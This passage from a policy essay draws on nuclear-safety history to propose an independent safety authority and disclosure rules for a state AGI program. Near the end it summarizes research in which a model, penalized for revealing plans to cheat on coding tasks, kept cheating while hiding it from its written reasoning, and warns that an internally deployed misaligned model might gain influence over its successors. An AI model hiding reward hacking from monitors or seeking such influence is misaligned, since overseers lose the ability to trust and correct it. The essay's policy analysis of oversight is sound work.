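The worst figures concern hospitals, where the department had little to gain from weak enforcement, so they suggest a small, neglected agency as much as a conflict of interest. But the department controlled the board's resources and had no reason to want a stronger board. The missing decommissioning plans are better evidence of the conflict, because they would have forced the department's own company to face a large future bill.

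In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government had introduced a bill to replace the board with a statutory authority. Critics pointed out that the council above the authority would be chaired by the prime minister and include the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and that the government could exempt defense facilities. The bill lapsed when the lower house was dissolved in 2014. A year later, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited at India's invitation and recommended writing the board's independence into law.

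### The SHANTI Act

On 18 December 2025, India's Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. An operator now needs a safety authorization from the board as well as a license from the government, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*. The board can inspect any nuclear plant and immediately shut down any that fails to meet safety standards, according to *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety* (2026) in the government magazine New India Samachar. The board also answers to Parliament, according to Vision IAS's *The Shanti Act, 2025* (2026). On paper, these provisions give India most of what the US AEC lacked.

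The department still has considerable influence. *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act*, a PWOnlyIAS guide for exam candidates, notes that the department forms the committee that selects the board's members. It adds that the government may set up other regulators for "strategic" activities, a term the Act does not clearly define. An AGI program would almost certainly count as strategic under any similar law.

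So far the department has also written much of the detail. In August 2026 it released draft rules on operators' liability, insurance and financial security, according to Indian Infrastructure's *DAE issues Draft SHANTI Rules, 2026*. Before loading any fuel, operators would have to set aside money to close and dismantle the plant, one of the main provisions listed in Vision IAS's *Draft SHANTI Rules, 2026 released by the Government* (2026). This would partly address the auditor's complaint about decommissioning.

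The pressure on the board will grow. World Nuclear News reported in *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* that India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. That is about twelve times what it has now. The board's independence will matter most when it has to refuse the department a reactor, and the law is too new for anyone to know whether the board will do so.

### The US Navy's reactors

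Naval Reactors, the organization that designs and maintains the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, also sets and enforces its own safety rules. Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover founded it in the late 1940s while holding posts in both the Navy and the US AEC, and led it until 1982. The Navy has run nuclear ships since 1955 and counts more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, killing 228 people, but the Navy did not attribute either loss to a failure of the reactor core.

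Much of this evidence comes from the program itself, and much of its work is secret, but outsiders have reviewed parts of it. Congress's auditors investigated complaints about its laboratories and concluded in 1991 that its safety practices were adequate. The civilian safeguards committee reviewed early naval reactors, and the NRC has advised on later designs. Nobody has produced evidence of a hidden meltdown, and a serious accident aboard a ship would be hard to hide for decades.

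Strict management is part of the explanation. Rickover personally interviewed officers before they could join the nuclear fleet, and his representatives at shipyards reported directly to headquarters. He also abandoned designs that caused trouble. The submarine *Seawolf* went to sea in 1957 with a sodium-cooled reactor. The reactor leaked and was difficult to repair, so he soon replaced it with a water-cooled one. Meanwhile, the US AEC was helping Detroit Edison build a far larger sodium-cooled reactor beside a lake.

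But management cannot be the whole explanation, because Milton Shaw had worked for Rickover and brought the same demanding style to the US AEC's civilian reactors, where it silenced the experts on core cooling. The two organizations had different reasons to listen to their experts. Rickover had no reactors to sell and did not need to persuade a town to accept one. His customer was the Navy, whose sailors slept near the core, and one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to the whole fleet. A mistake would have harmed the Navy itself first, whereas a mistake in Shaw's program would have harmed people living near a power station.

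The Navy also repeated a few designs many times, so engineers could apply what they learned from each ship to the next. France likewise built most of its power reactors to a few standard designs while its safety regulators worked inside the industry ministry, and it has had no major accident. A combined body seems to do best when the technology is settled and the builders suffer from their own errors. AGI would be new, and most of the people it could harm would be outside the program.

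### Did a separate regulator stop American reactors?

The most common objection to the 1974 split is that an agency whose only job is safety gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity, so it keeps adding rules. President Trump made this case in a May 2025 executive order, which noted that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of the reactors authorized since then, only two had entered commercial operation.

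The dates do not fit that explanation well. The NRC was nearly four years old by the end of 1978, so it authorized some of those 133 reactors. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, before the NRC could have had much effect, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The two recent exceptions, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 but did not start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original budget. The contractor's problems on the site explain much of that delay.

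The objection is still partly right. After Three Mile Island, new rules forced companies to redesign and rebuild parts of plants already under construction, which was very expensive when interest rates were high. Part of that expense arose because reactors had been licensed before anyone had properly tested their safety systems. The objection is weaker for an AGI program, because many supporters of a separate regulator want it to be able to slow the work down.

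### Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety

In 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article 8 requires each member to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Members must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

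The wording of the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves room for evasion. India joined in 2005 with its board still reporting to its Atomic Energy Commission. Japan joined in the 1990s but kept its regulators inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured the regulators. Members review one another's reports every few years, but the convention has no inspectors and no penalties. It also covers only civilian power plants on land, which excludes military reactors and weapons laboratories.

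### A provision for an AGI charter

These cases support a separate regulator for a state AGI program, with more authority than the NRC has over government work and more independence than India's board has from its department. A program that has already spent billions on a training run will have the momentum Douglas described, so the regulator should require one license before training and a second before anyone uses the model.

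To address Price and Mitchell's worry about expertise, the regulator should have its own laboratory, and its staff should be able to work alongside the program's engineers. The laboratory would also prevent someone like Shaw from deciding which hazards anyone studies. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which can refuse a training run, comes close to this design, but she also makes it part of the project's leadership, and the historical record is evidence against doing that.

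The Navy's experience suggests that a legislature might relax these rules after many years of safe operation with a stable technology. It gives no support for starting without them. The provision could read:

> No one may begin a training run above the size set by law, or use the resulting model, without a license from the Safety Authority. The Authority shall take no part in building or promoting AI. The legislature shall set the Authority's budget, and neither the program nor its parent department may choose or dismiss the Authority's members. The Authority shall have its own laboratory and full access to the program's models, records and staff. Before a license takes effect, the Authority shall send its decision, the advice it received and any dissent to the legislature's oversight committee. These rules also apply to secret and military work.

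## What secrecy does to safety accountability

A safety authority can refuse a license only on the basis of what it knows, and most of what it knows comes from the people it regulates. In a secret program, those people also decide who may see their records. Officials usually defend this secrecy as protection against foreign enemies, and sometimes it is. But the atomic programs also hid hazards from patients and their lawyers, from legislators voting on accident insurance, and, in the Soviet Union, from the engineers at the controls. A rule that would have prevented one of these concealments often would not have prevented the others.

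### Human experiments and "legal suits"

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the US AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Laboratories wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of the metal so they could set limits for their workers. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He thought it disclosed nothing that the declassification guide protected.

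The US AEC overruled him. In February 1947 one of its declassification officers warned that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that without consent documents the government was open to a "devastating lawsuit". *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter in the 1995 report of President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, records this warning. That July, two research directors at Argonne National Laboratory thought that releasing the report would not harm the national interest. The US AEC refused again, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

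On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US AEC instructed its Oak Ridge office to classify as secret, and not release, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He exempted papers on treatments that helped patients. In the full text, which Valtin (2012) posted in *U.S. AEC document*, Haywood also asked the office to check whether copies had reached the Department of Commerce. He did not mention a foreign enemy, although officials said for decades afterward that the secrecy was only for national security, as Deseret News reported in *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

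The US AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, did try to stop such experiments. The same month, he required that any future experiment offer the patient some hope of benefit, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. But few researchers seem to have received his rules. The US AEC also applied the same conditions when deciding which old experiments it could declassify, so those that failed to meet them stayed secret, including all 17 of the plutonium injections that came before the rules.

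Since 1951, presidents have limited classification to national security, and the current order, from 2009, forbids officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. These limits have helped less than they should, because officials can nearly always find a security reason to classify a document that would embarrass their agency. Aftergood (2011) argues that the principles behind classification are so broad that bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy can shape individual decisions. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*. The committee also found that officials had told researchers to keep unclassified work from the press.

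AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed it. That may well be right for the experiments, which mostly involved small numbers of people, but it is harder to believe about fallout.

### Fallout in Nevada and Utah

The US AEC could not hide the bomb tests it began in Nevada in January 1951, because people could see the flashes from hundreds of miles away. It tried instead to control how much they worried. On 19 May 1953 it exploded a bomb named Harry, and the wind carried the fallout toward St. George, Utah. The yield was 32 kilotons, 20 kilotons more than the US AEC's chief medical officer considered advisable, according to the Nuclear Museum. That spring's tests caused half of all the radiation exposure that people within 300 miles received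 from Nevada testing. Officials asked residents of St. George to stay indoors for a few hours, then assured them that the radiation had not reached a dangerous level. In a 1957 booklet, the US AEC told the test site's neighbors, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

Fallout had fogged Eastman Kodak's film, and after the company complained in 1951, the US AEC began telling film manufacturers in advance where fallout was likely to land. It did not give dairy farmers or parents the same warning.

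Children had more to lose from the fallout than Kodak did. Radioactive iodine settles on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. It has a half-life of eight days, so parents could have avoided most of the dose by using powdered milk for a few weeks, but only if they had known at once. *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks* (Simon, Bouville and Land, 2006) estimated that the Nevada tests might cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the United States, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000.

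Some of the reassurance was sincere. In 1953 the US AEC's scientists were mainly watching radiation from outside the body and had not worked out the dose from milk. But the commissioners did not want to find a reason to stop testing. At a closed meeting in February 1955, Thomas Murray told his colleagues, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests." The following year he voted against the Fermi reactor. He saw danger more easily in the reactor program, which he doubted, than in the tests, which he thought the country needed.

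### The accident study that Congress did not see

WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for Congress, estimated that the worst reactor accident might cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Opponents of nuclear power quoted it constantly. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the US AEC for an update, which supporters hoped would be less frightening.

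The new figures were much worse, because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts them at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The US AEC hoped to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely, and hired a company to calculate the odds. Reactors had so little operating experience that the company could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A country with 1,000 reactors might therefore have as many as two a year. A second method, based partly on judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

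The US AEC decided not to publish its new estimate of the damage a nuclear accident could cause. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but did not give the committee the new figures. That September, Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years. The Act limited compensation for an accident to $560 million, about a thirtieth of the damage in the unpublished estimate.

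The US AEC withheld the update without ever classifying it, as the NRC's historian points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). It turned down requests from antinuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, and released the update in 1973 after the lawyer Myron Cherry threatened to sue. A ban on improper classification would not have helped Gravel, because there was no classification to challenge.

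Brookhaven had assumed that the cooling and the containment would both fail, and the officials reasonably worried that a headline about 45,000 deaths would omit how unlikely that was. But they could have published the assumptions along with the number. Withholding the update also let them put off the question of how likely an accident was.

The commissioners finally took up that question in 1972, when they recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study. By then Gravel, the courts and the new Environmental Protection Agency were pressing them. One commissioner, James Ramey, opposed including casualties at all. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a core-melt accident with serious health effects at one in a million.

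Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 was less comforting. It put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000 and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. Five years later, a small leak and human error melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. The US AEC had approved the study largely for public relations, and it had many flaws, but it identified a hazard that the agency's own experts had overlooked.

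### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, in northwest England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland, so local people received the most urgent warning. A committee under Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's first atomic bomb, interviewed 37 people in nine days and examined 73 exhibits. It delivered its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October.

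The day before, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and President Eisenhower had announced a plan to resume the nuclear cooperation that Congress had cut off in 1946. Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing Penney's report would not be in the public interest, and officials collected the copies. The government published a White Paper based on the report in November but kept the original secret until January 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that a spokesman for Britain's Atomic Energy Authority then said Macmillan's government had worried mainly about how the Americans would react. A team of American atomic officials had learned the findings at the time, so Macmillan was presumably more afraid of Congress, which had to change the law.

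The newspapers of 1988 probably overstated how much Macmillan had hidden about the 1957 Windscale fire. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, told parliament that the released papers contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects, and that the government had issued four White Papers within a year of it (Hansard, 1988). The first mentioned poor instruments and weak organization as well as mistakes by the staff. But for thirty years nobody outside the government could compare that summary with Penney's report. The men at Windscale, who thought the White Paper blamed them unfairly, could not use the report to defend themselves.

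### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

Secrecy is most dangerous when it keeps a hazard from the people operating the machine. The Soviet RBMK reactor had two flaws that its operators did not properly understand. Water in the core absorbed some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so when the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up. The control rods were meant to slow the reaction, but each had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When a fully raised rod was lowered, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could increase the power for the first few seconds.

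On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel broke in the first reactor of the Chernobyl type, near Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. According to a Soviet commission's report included in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, the ministry responsible for the design appointed experts, who understood that the reactor's own characteristics had caused the accident. In 1976 they called for work on a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one channel, and the managers of similar plants never learned the actual cause.

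In late 1983, engineers starting up two new reactors, one of them Chernobyl's Unit 4, measured the effect of the rods directly. The chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger. The operators knew they should keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but thought the purpose was to spread the power evenly. The Soviet commission found that they "had no idea" the emergency shutdown depended on it.

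Early on 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a delayed test at very low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. They pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what began the surge in power, but thought the rods had probably made a decisive contribution. They also strongly criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot. Operators who knew about the fault in the rods might have stopped earlier, and the designers could have corrected it. The designers announced the main repairs within six weeks of the explosion.

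The IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between organizations and did not name secrecy as the cause, but the two are difficult to separate here. The ministry that designed the reactor also made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was one of its divisions. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl, all of them state secrets that even plant managers did not know about. Soviet scientists also misled foreign experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, where they said the operators had caused the disaster and left out the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account and did not correct it until 1992.

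### India's secrecy clauses

Section 18 of India's Atomic Energy Act of 1962 let the government restrict information about any existing or proposed atomic plant, including how it operated. Anyone who disclosed restricted information, or tried to obtain it, could go to prison for up to five years. Officials also needed permission to reveal anything they had learned in their work under the Act, and none of these rules made an exception for safety.

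In 1995 the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, then under A. Gopalakrishnan, compiled a report on about 130 safety problems at the atomic department's installations. The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, went to court to obtain it. The government replied that foreign analysts could use the report to work out what the country's strategic facilities were doing. In January 2004 the Supreme Court accepted this argument and upheld section 18, allowing the government to withhold the whole report rather than only the pages that might have revealed such information.

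Parliament passed a Right to Information Act the following year. It overrides older secrecy laws, though it exempts information that would harm India's security or strategic interests. The SHANTI Act of 2025 replaced the 1962 Act but kept a power to restrict nuclear information. Critics object that section 39 of the new Act exempts that information from the Right to Information Act. If they are right, the public has a weaker claim to see the regulator's findings, even though the new Act strengthens the regulator.

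### The case for secrecy

Some secrets are worth keeping. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists closely copied the design for their first test in August 1949. Historians usually estimate that spies saved them a year or two.

A stolen AI model would be easier to use than a stolen blueprint. Fuchs's contacts still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. The thief can also train away its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 distinct ways to attack the systems that hold model weights. Supporters of openness have to accept that a badly protected program could itself be dangerous, since someone with no safety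 rules might steal its most powerful model.

Information about progress can be dangerous too. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that rivals would sabotage a project that got close to superintelligence, publishing a startling test result could provoke an attack. Engineers may also write less candidly about mistakes if they expect newspapers to print what they write. To encourage candor in American aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe their errors, and NASA removes the names before it publishes the reports.

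### Can design secrets be separated from safety facts?

In 1944, Manhattan Project workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing how much in one place could start a chain reaction, because the army had not told them. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger. Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, who later recalled telling the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew the facts. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant after learning how neutrons behave in water, without needing to know how to build a bomb.

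The fallout forecasts that the Atomic Energy Commission gave Kodak did not reveal bomb designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still separates safety information from security information for civilian reactors. It publishes reports of mishaps, often within a day or so, and keeps the plants' defenses against attack confidential under a separate legal category.

Safety information cannot always be separated from design secrets. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and made its crew ill. The US Atomic Energy Commission (1955) published the fallout pattern the following February, after Japanese scientists had analyzed the ash. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used their results to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium. The doctors treating the fishermen needed to know what was in the ash, but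 anyone with that information could also learn a secret of the bomb's design.

Windscale produced a similar problem. The reactor made polonium-210 for the devices that started the chain reaction in British bombs, and the fire released some of it. In the early 1980s, government radiation experts left polonium out of their first estimate of the cancers the fire caused. They added it after an outside researcher pointed out the omission. At Chernobyl, the danger came from the shape of the control rods, a basic part of the reactor's design.

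A legal definition based on subject matter, like that of Restricted Data, is therefore the wrong way to decide what is secret. A similar law covering "all data on the development of AGI" would make the results of a failed safety test secret before anyone had read them. It would be better to ask who needs a fact to prevent harm, and how soon. At Oak Ridge, the workers needed the facts immediately and the public could wait, but in St. George the public needed them immediately.

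### What an AGI program could keep secret

For AI, the answer might look like this:

| Information | Harm if it becomes public | Who needs it for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief gets a working system and can remove its safeguards | The regulator, on the program's own secure computers |
| Training methods | A rival catches up sooner | The regulator, and staff who test the model |
| Defenses against theft and sabotage | An attacker learns where to strike | The regulator and security inspectors |
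| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Details may help someone build a weapon; progress may alarm a rival | The regulator in full; legislators and the public in summary |
| Incidents | Embarrassment, and sometimes a clue to a weakness that nobody has fixed | Everyone working with similar models, at once; the public after any urgent repair |
| Internal use of unreleased models | A rival learns how advanced the program is | The regulator before the use begins; legislators regularly |

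Training methods are the closest equivalent of the control rods. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed why in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. An inspector who didn't know about this training could easily conclude from the finished model's clean reasoning that the model was honest.

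The biggest gap in accountability is likely to be developers' internal use of their models. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, studied this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper warns that a developer could use its best models for a long time to speed up its own research without telling anyone outside. Meanwhile, a model with the wrong goals might gain influence over its successors, or a few people might gain enormous power unnoticed. The paper recommends that developers test models before using them internally and share information about that use with selected outsiders, including governments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, finds that recent American and European rules often leave it unclear whether they cover models used internally. The rules also tend to rely on checks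 at a single moment, although developers keep changing the models they use.

A state AGI program might never release a model. Companies publish many of their safety results when they launch a product, partly because customers and journalists expect it. A secret government laboratory would use AI only internally, so it would have no launch to prompt publication.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, offers some useful wording for an AGI charter. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They may remove sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. California could not impose these rules on a federal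 program, and the summary rule applies only when a developer has made an assessment, so a charter would have to require the assessments too.

It would also have to take the decision to withhold information away from the program. Haywood was protecting his own agency from lawsuits, and the US AEC was protecting its own reactors when it kept the Brookhaven figures. The safety regulator would be a better judge, although it may have failures of its own to hide and should have to explain each decision to legislators. The time limits below are a matter of judgment, but there should be some:

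> Nobody may withhold information to avoid embarrassment, legal claims or delay to the program. The program may keep model weights, training methods and security measures from the public, but not from the Safety Authority. The program must assess the risks of each new model and report them to the Authority before using the model internally, and must report every safety incident within 24 hours. It must promptly tell everyone who builds, tests or operates a model about its known hazards and about incidents with similar models. The Authority must publish a summary of every serious incident and every safety study within 90 days, including studies the program abandoned. The Authority may delay publication or omit details only if they would help someone steal, copy, misuse or attack a system, and must give its reasons to the legislature's oversight committee. Each decision to delay or omit lapses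 after one year unless the Authority renews it. If people outside the program need a fact to protect themselves from immediate harm, the Authority must tell them at once.

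## Whether in-house experts can object and be heard

Supporters of an autonomous commission rely on its scientists to notice hazards early and speak up. The core cooling researchers did both, and some of them lost their posts. But they were middle-ranking staff, far below the commissioners. The US AEC's most eminent advisers could write to its chairman directly, and NASA did most of its work in public, so experts there should have had the best chance to object and be heard.

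### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, some American physicists and legislators wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The commissioners asked for the opinion of the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer still chaired. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

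No member of the General Advisory Committee supported the crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee (1949) said that the only way to test a design was to build and explode it, and that the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make. The members still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. If it succeeded, the bomb's power would have no natural limit, because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more. Even a version small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles.

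The members concluded that such a weapon would mainly kill civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge. In the same report, the committee supported other nuclear weapons work, urging the US AEC to study how to make more fissionable material and to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

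The commissioners were divided. Lilienthal (1949) told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that he, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth opposed building the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a monopoly on it.

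On 31 January 1950 Truman sided with the minority and announced that he had told the US AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). The advisers had wanted the government to declassify enough for the public to understand the choice. Instead, Truman told Lilienthal that day to release no further official information without presidential approval.

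The advisers still had a fair hearing. The commissioners asked for their opinion, the advisers gave it frankly and in writing, and it reached the president along with the arguments against it. Which weapons a country should own is a political question, and an elected president may overrule physicists on it. Their technical forecast was good, since the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb three years later. Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they were right about the policy too, because American atomic bombs would have deterred the Soviet Union even if it had built the Super first.

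### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the US AEC, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives whom the Army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman decided to develop it.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprinted part of the cross-examination, in which Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear to the commissioners that its opposition to a super bomb was not permanent. Roger Robb, the US AEC's lawyer, then read him the 1949 line about never producing one, and Oppenheimer had to agree he had signed it. Robb could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to read, and the FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers.

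The case against Oppenheimer was not all pretext. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to Army security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, which any security board would take seriously. But the US AEC had known about the incident when it cleared him in 1947. The board voted two to one against him, and on 29 June the commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Smyth dissented. Thomas Murray, who two years later cast the only vote against the Fermi reactor, called Oppenheimer disloyal.

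The majority said they based their decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character, not on his advice about the bomb. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm rejected that explanation when she vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) said the process had broken the US AEC's own regulations. Her order concluded that the AEC's political leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*.

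The US AEC could revoke an expert's security clearance to silence him without answering his arguments. He could then no longer read about the classified work or discuss it with the people doing it. A secret AGI program would have the same power over every researcher it employed.

### Gofman and Tamplin

In 1963, at the US AEC's request, the physician and chemist John Gofman set up a division at Livermore to study the health effects of radiation. His colleague Arthur Tamplin got into trouble first. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed some 400,000 American infants, and Tamplin calculated that the number was closer to 4,000. US AEC officials were pleased with his criticism of Sternglass but wanted him to leave his own estimate out of his article, which he refused to do.

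That October, Gofman and Tamplin estimated that if the public's radiation exposure from the atomic industry reached the legal limit, an average of 0.17 rem per person a year, about 17,000 more Americans would develop cancer every year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. They wanted a limit ten times lower. The US AEC replied that the calculation was misleading, because reactors released so little radiation that the public would never receive anything close to the limit.

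That was a reasonable answer, but it didn't explain why the industry needed such a generous limit. In June 1971 the US AEC conceded much of the point by proposing design rules that would keep exposure near reactors to about a hundredth of the old limits. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the full legal dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and called the limit needlessly high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated the risk, but they were right that the limit was too loose.

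By then Livermore had taken away nearly all of Tamplin's dozen or so staff. Gofman lost the money for his cancer research and left in 1973. Officials denied punishing either man, and budgets were tight across the laboratory. A program can retaliate against scientists without firing them by withdrawing the assistants and equipment they depend on, which is hard to prove when budget cuts could also explain the loss.

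### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch would be about 26°F. Soot had leaked past the seals during the coldest previous launch, at 53°F. Cold rubber is stiff, so the engineers feared that the rings would move too slowly to seal the joints.

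They held a conference call with NASA that evening. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later questioned most of the participants. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not support Lund's conclusion.

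Thiokol then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his vote, and the company recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven on board.

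Mulloy had a point about the data, since soot had leaked on one earlier launch at 75°F and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked. But Lund's explanation for changing his mind shows that the burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to convince Marshall that they were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which nobody could do.

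The objection also went no further than the people who had rejected it, because Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it on. The launch director, the director of the Kennedy Space Center and the two top shuttle managers all testified that they had not known about the objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had.

NASA had safety staff, but nobody invited them to the call about whether to launch Challenger. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Rogers Commission noted that no witness had mentioned them until the hearings were well under way. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality control reported to the official in charge of developing the hardware. Nobody had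 plotted the history of damage to the booster joints and their seals, which would have shown that it was becoming more frequent. Only one joint was damaged in the first nine flights, but at least one was damaged in more than half of the next sixteen.

### How a fault becomes normal

NASA kept flying after all that damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that most of those involved had followed the rules. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept something its own standards would once have ruled out. When she began studying the records, she had expected to confirm the usual explanation, that managers risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

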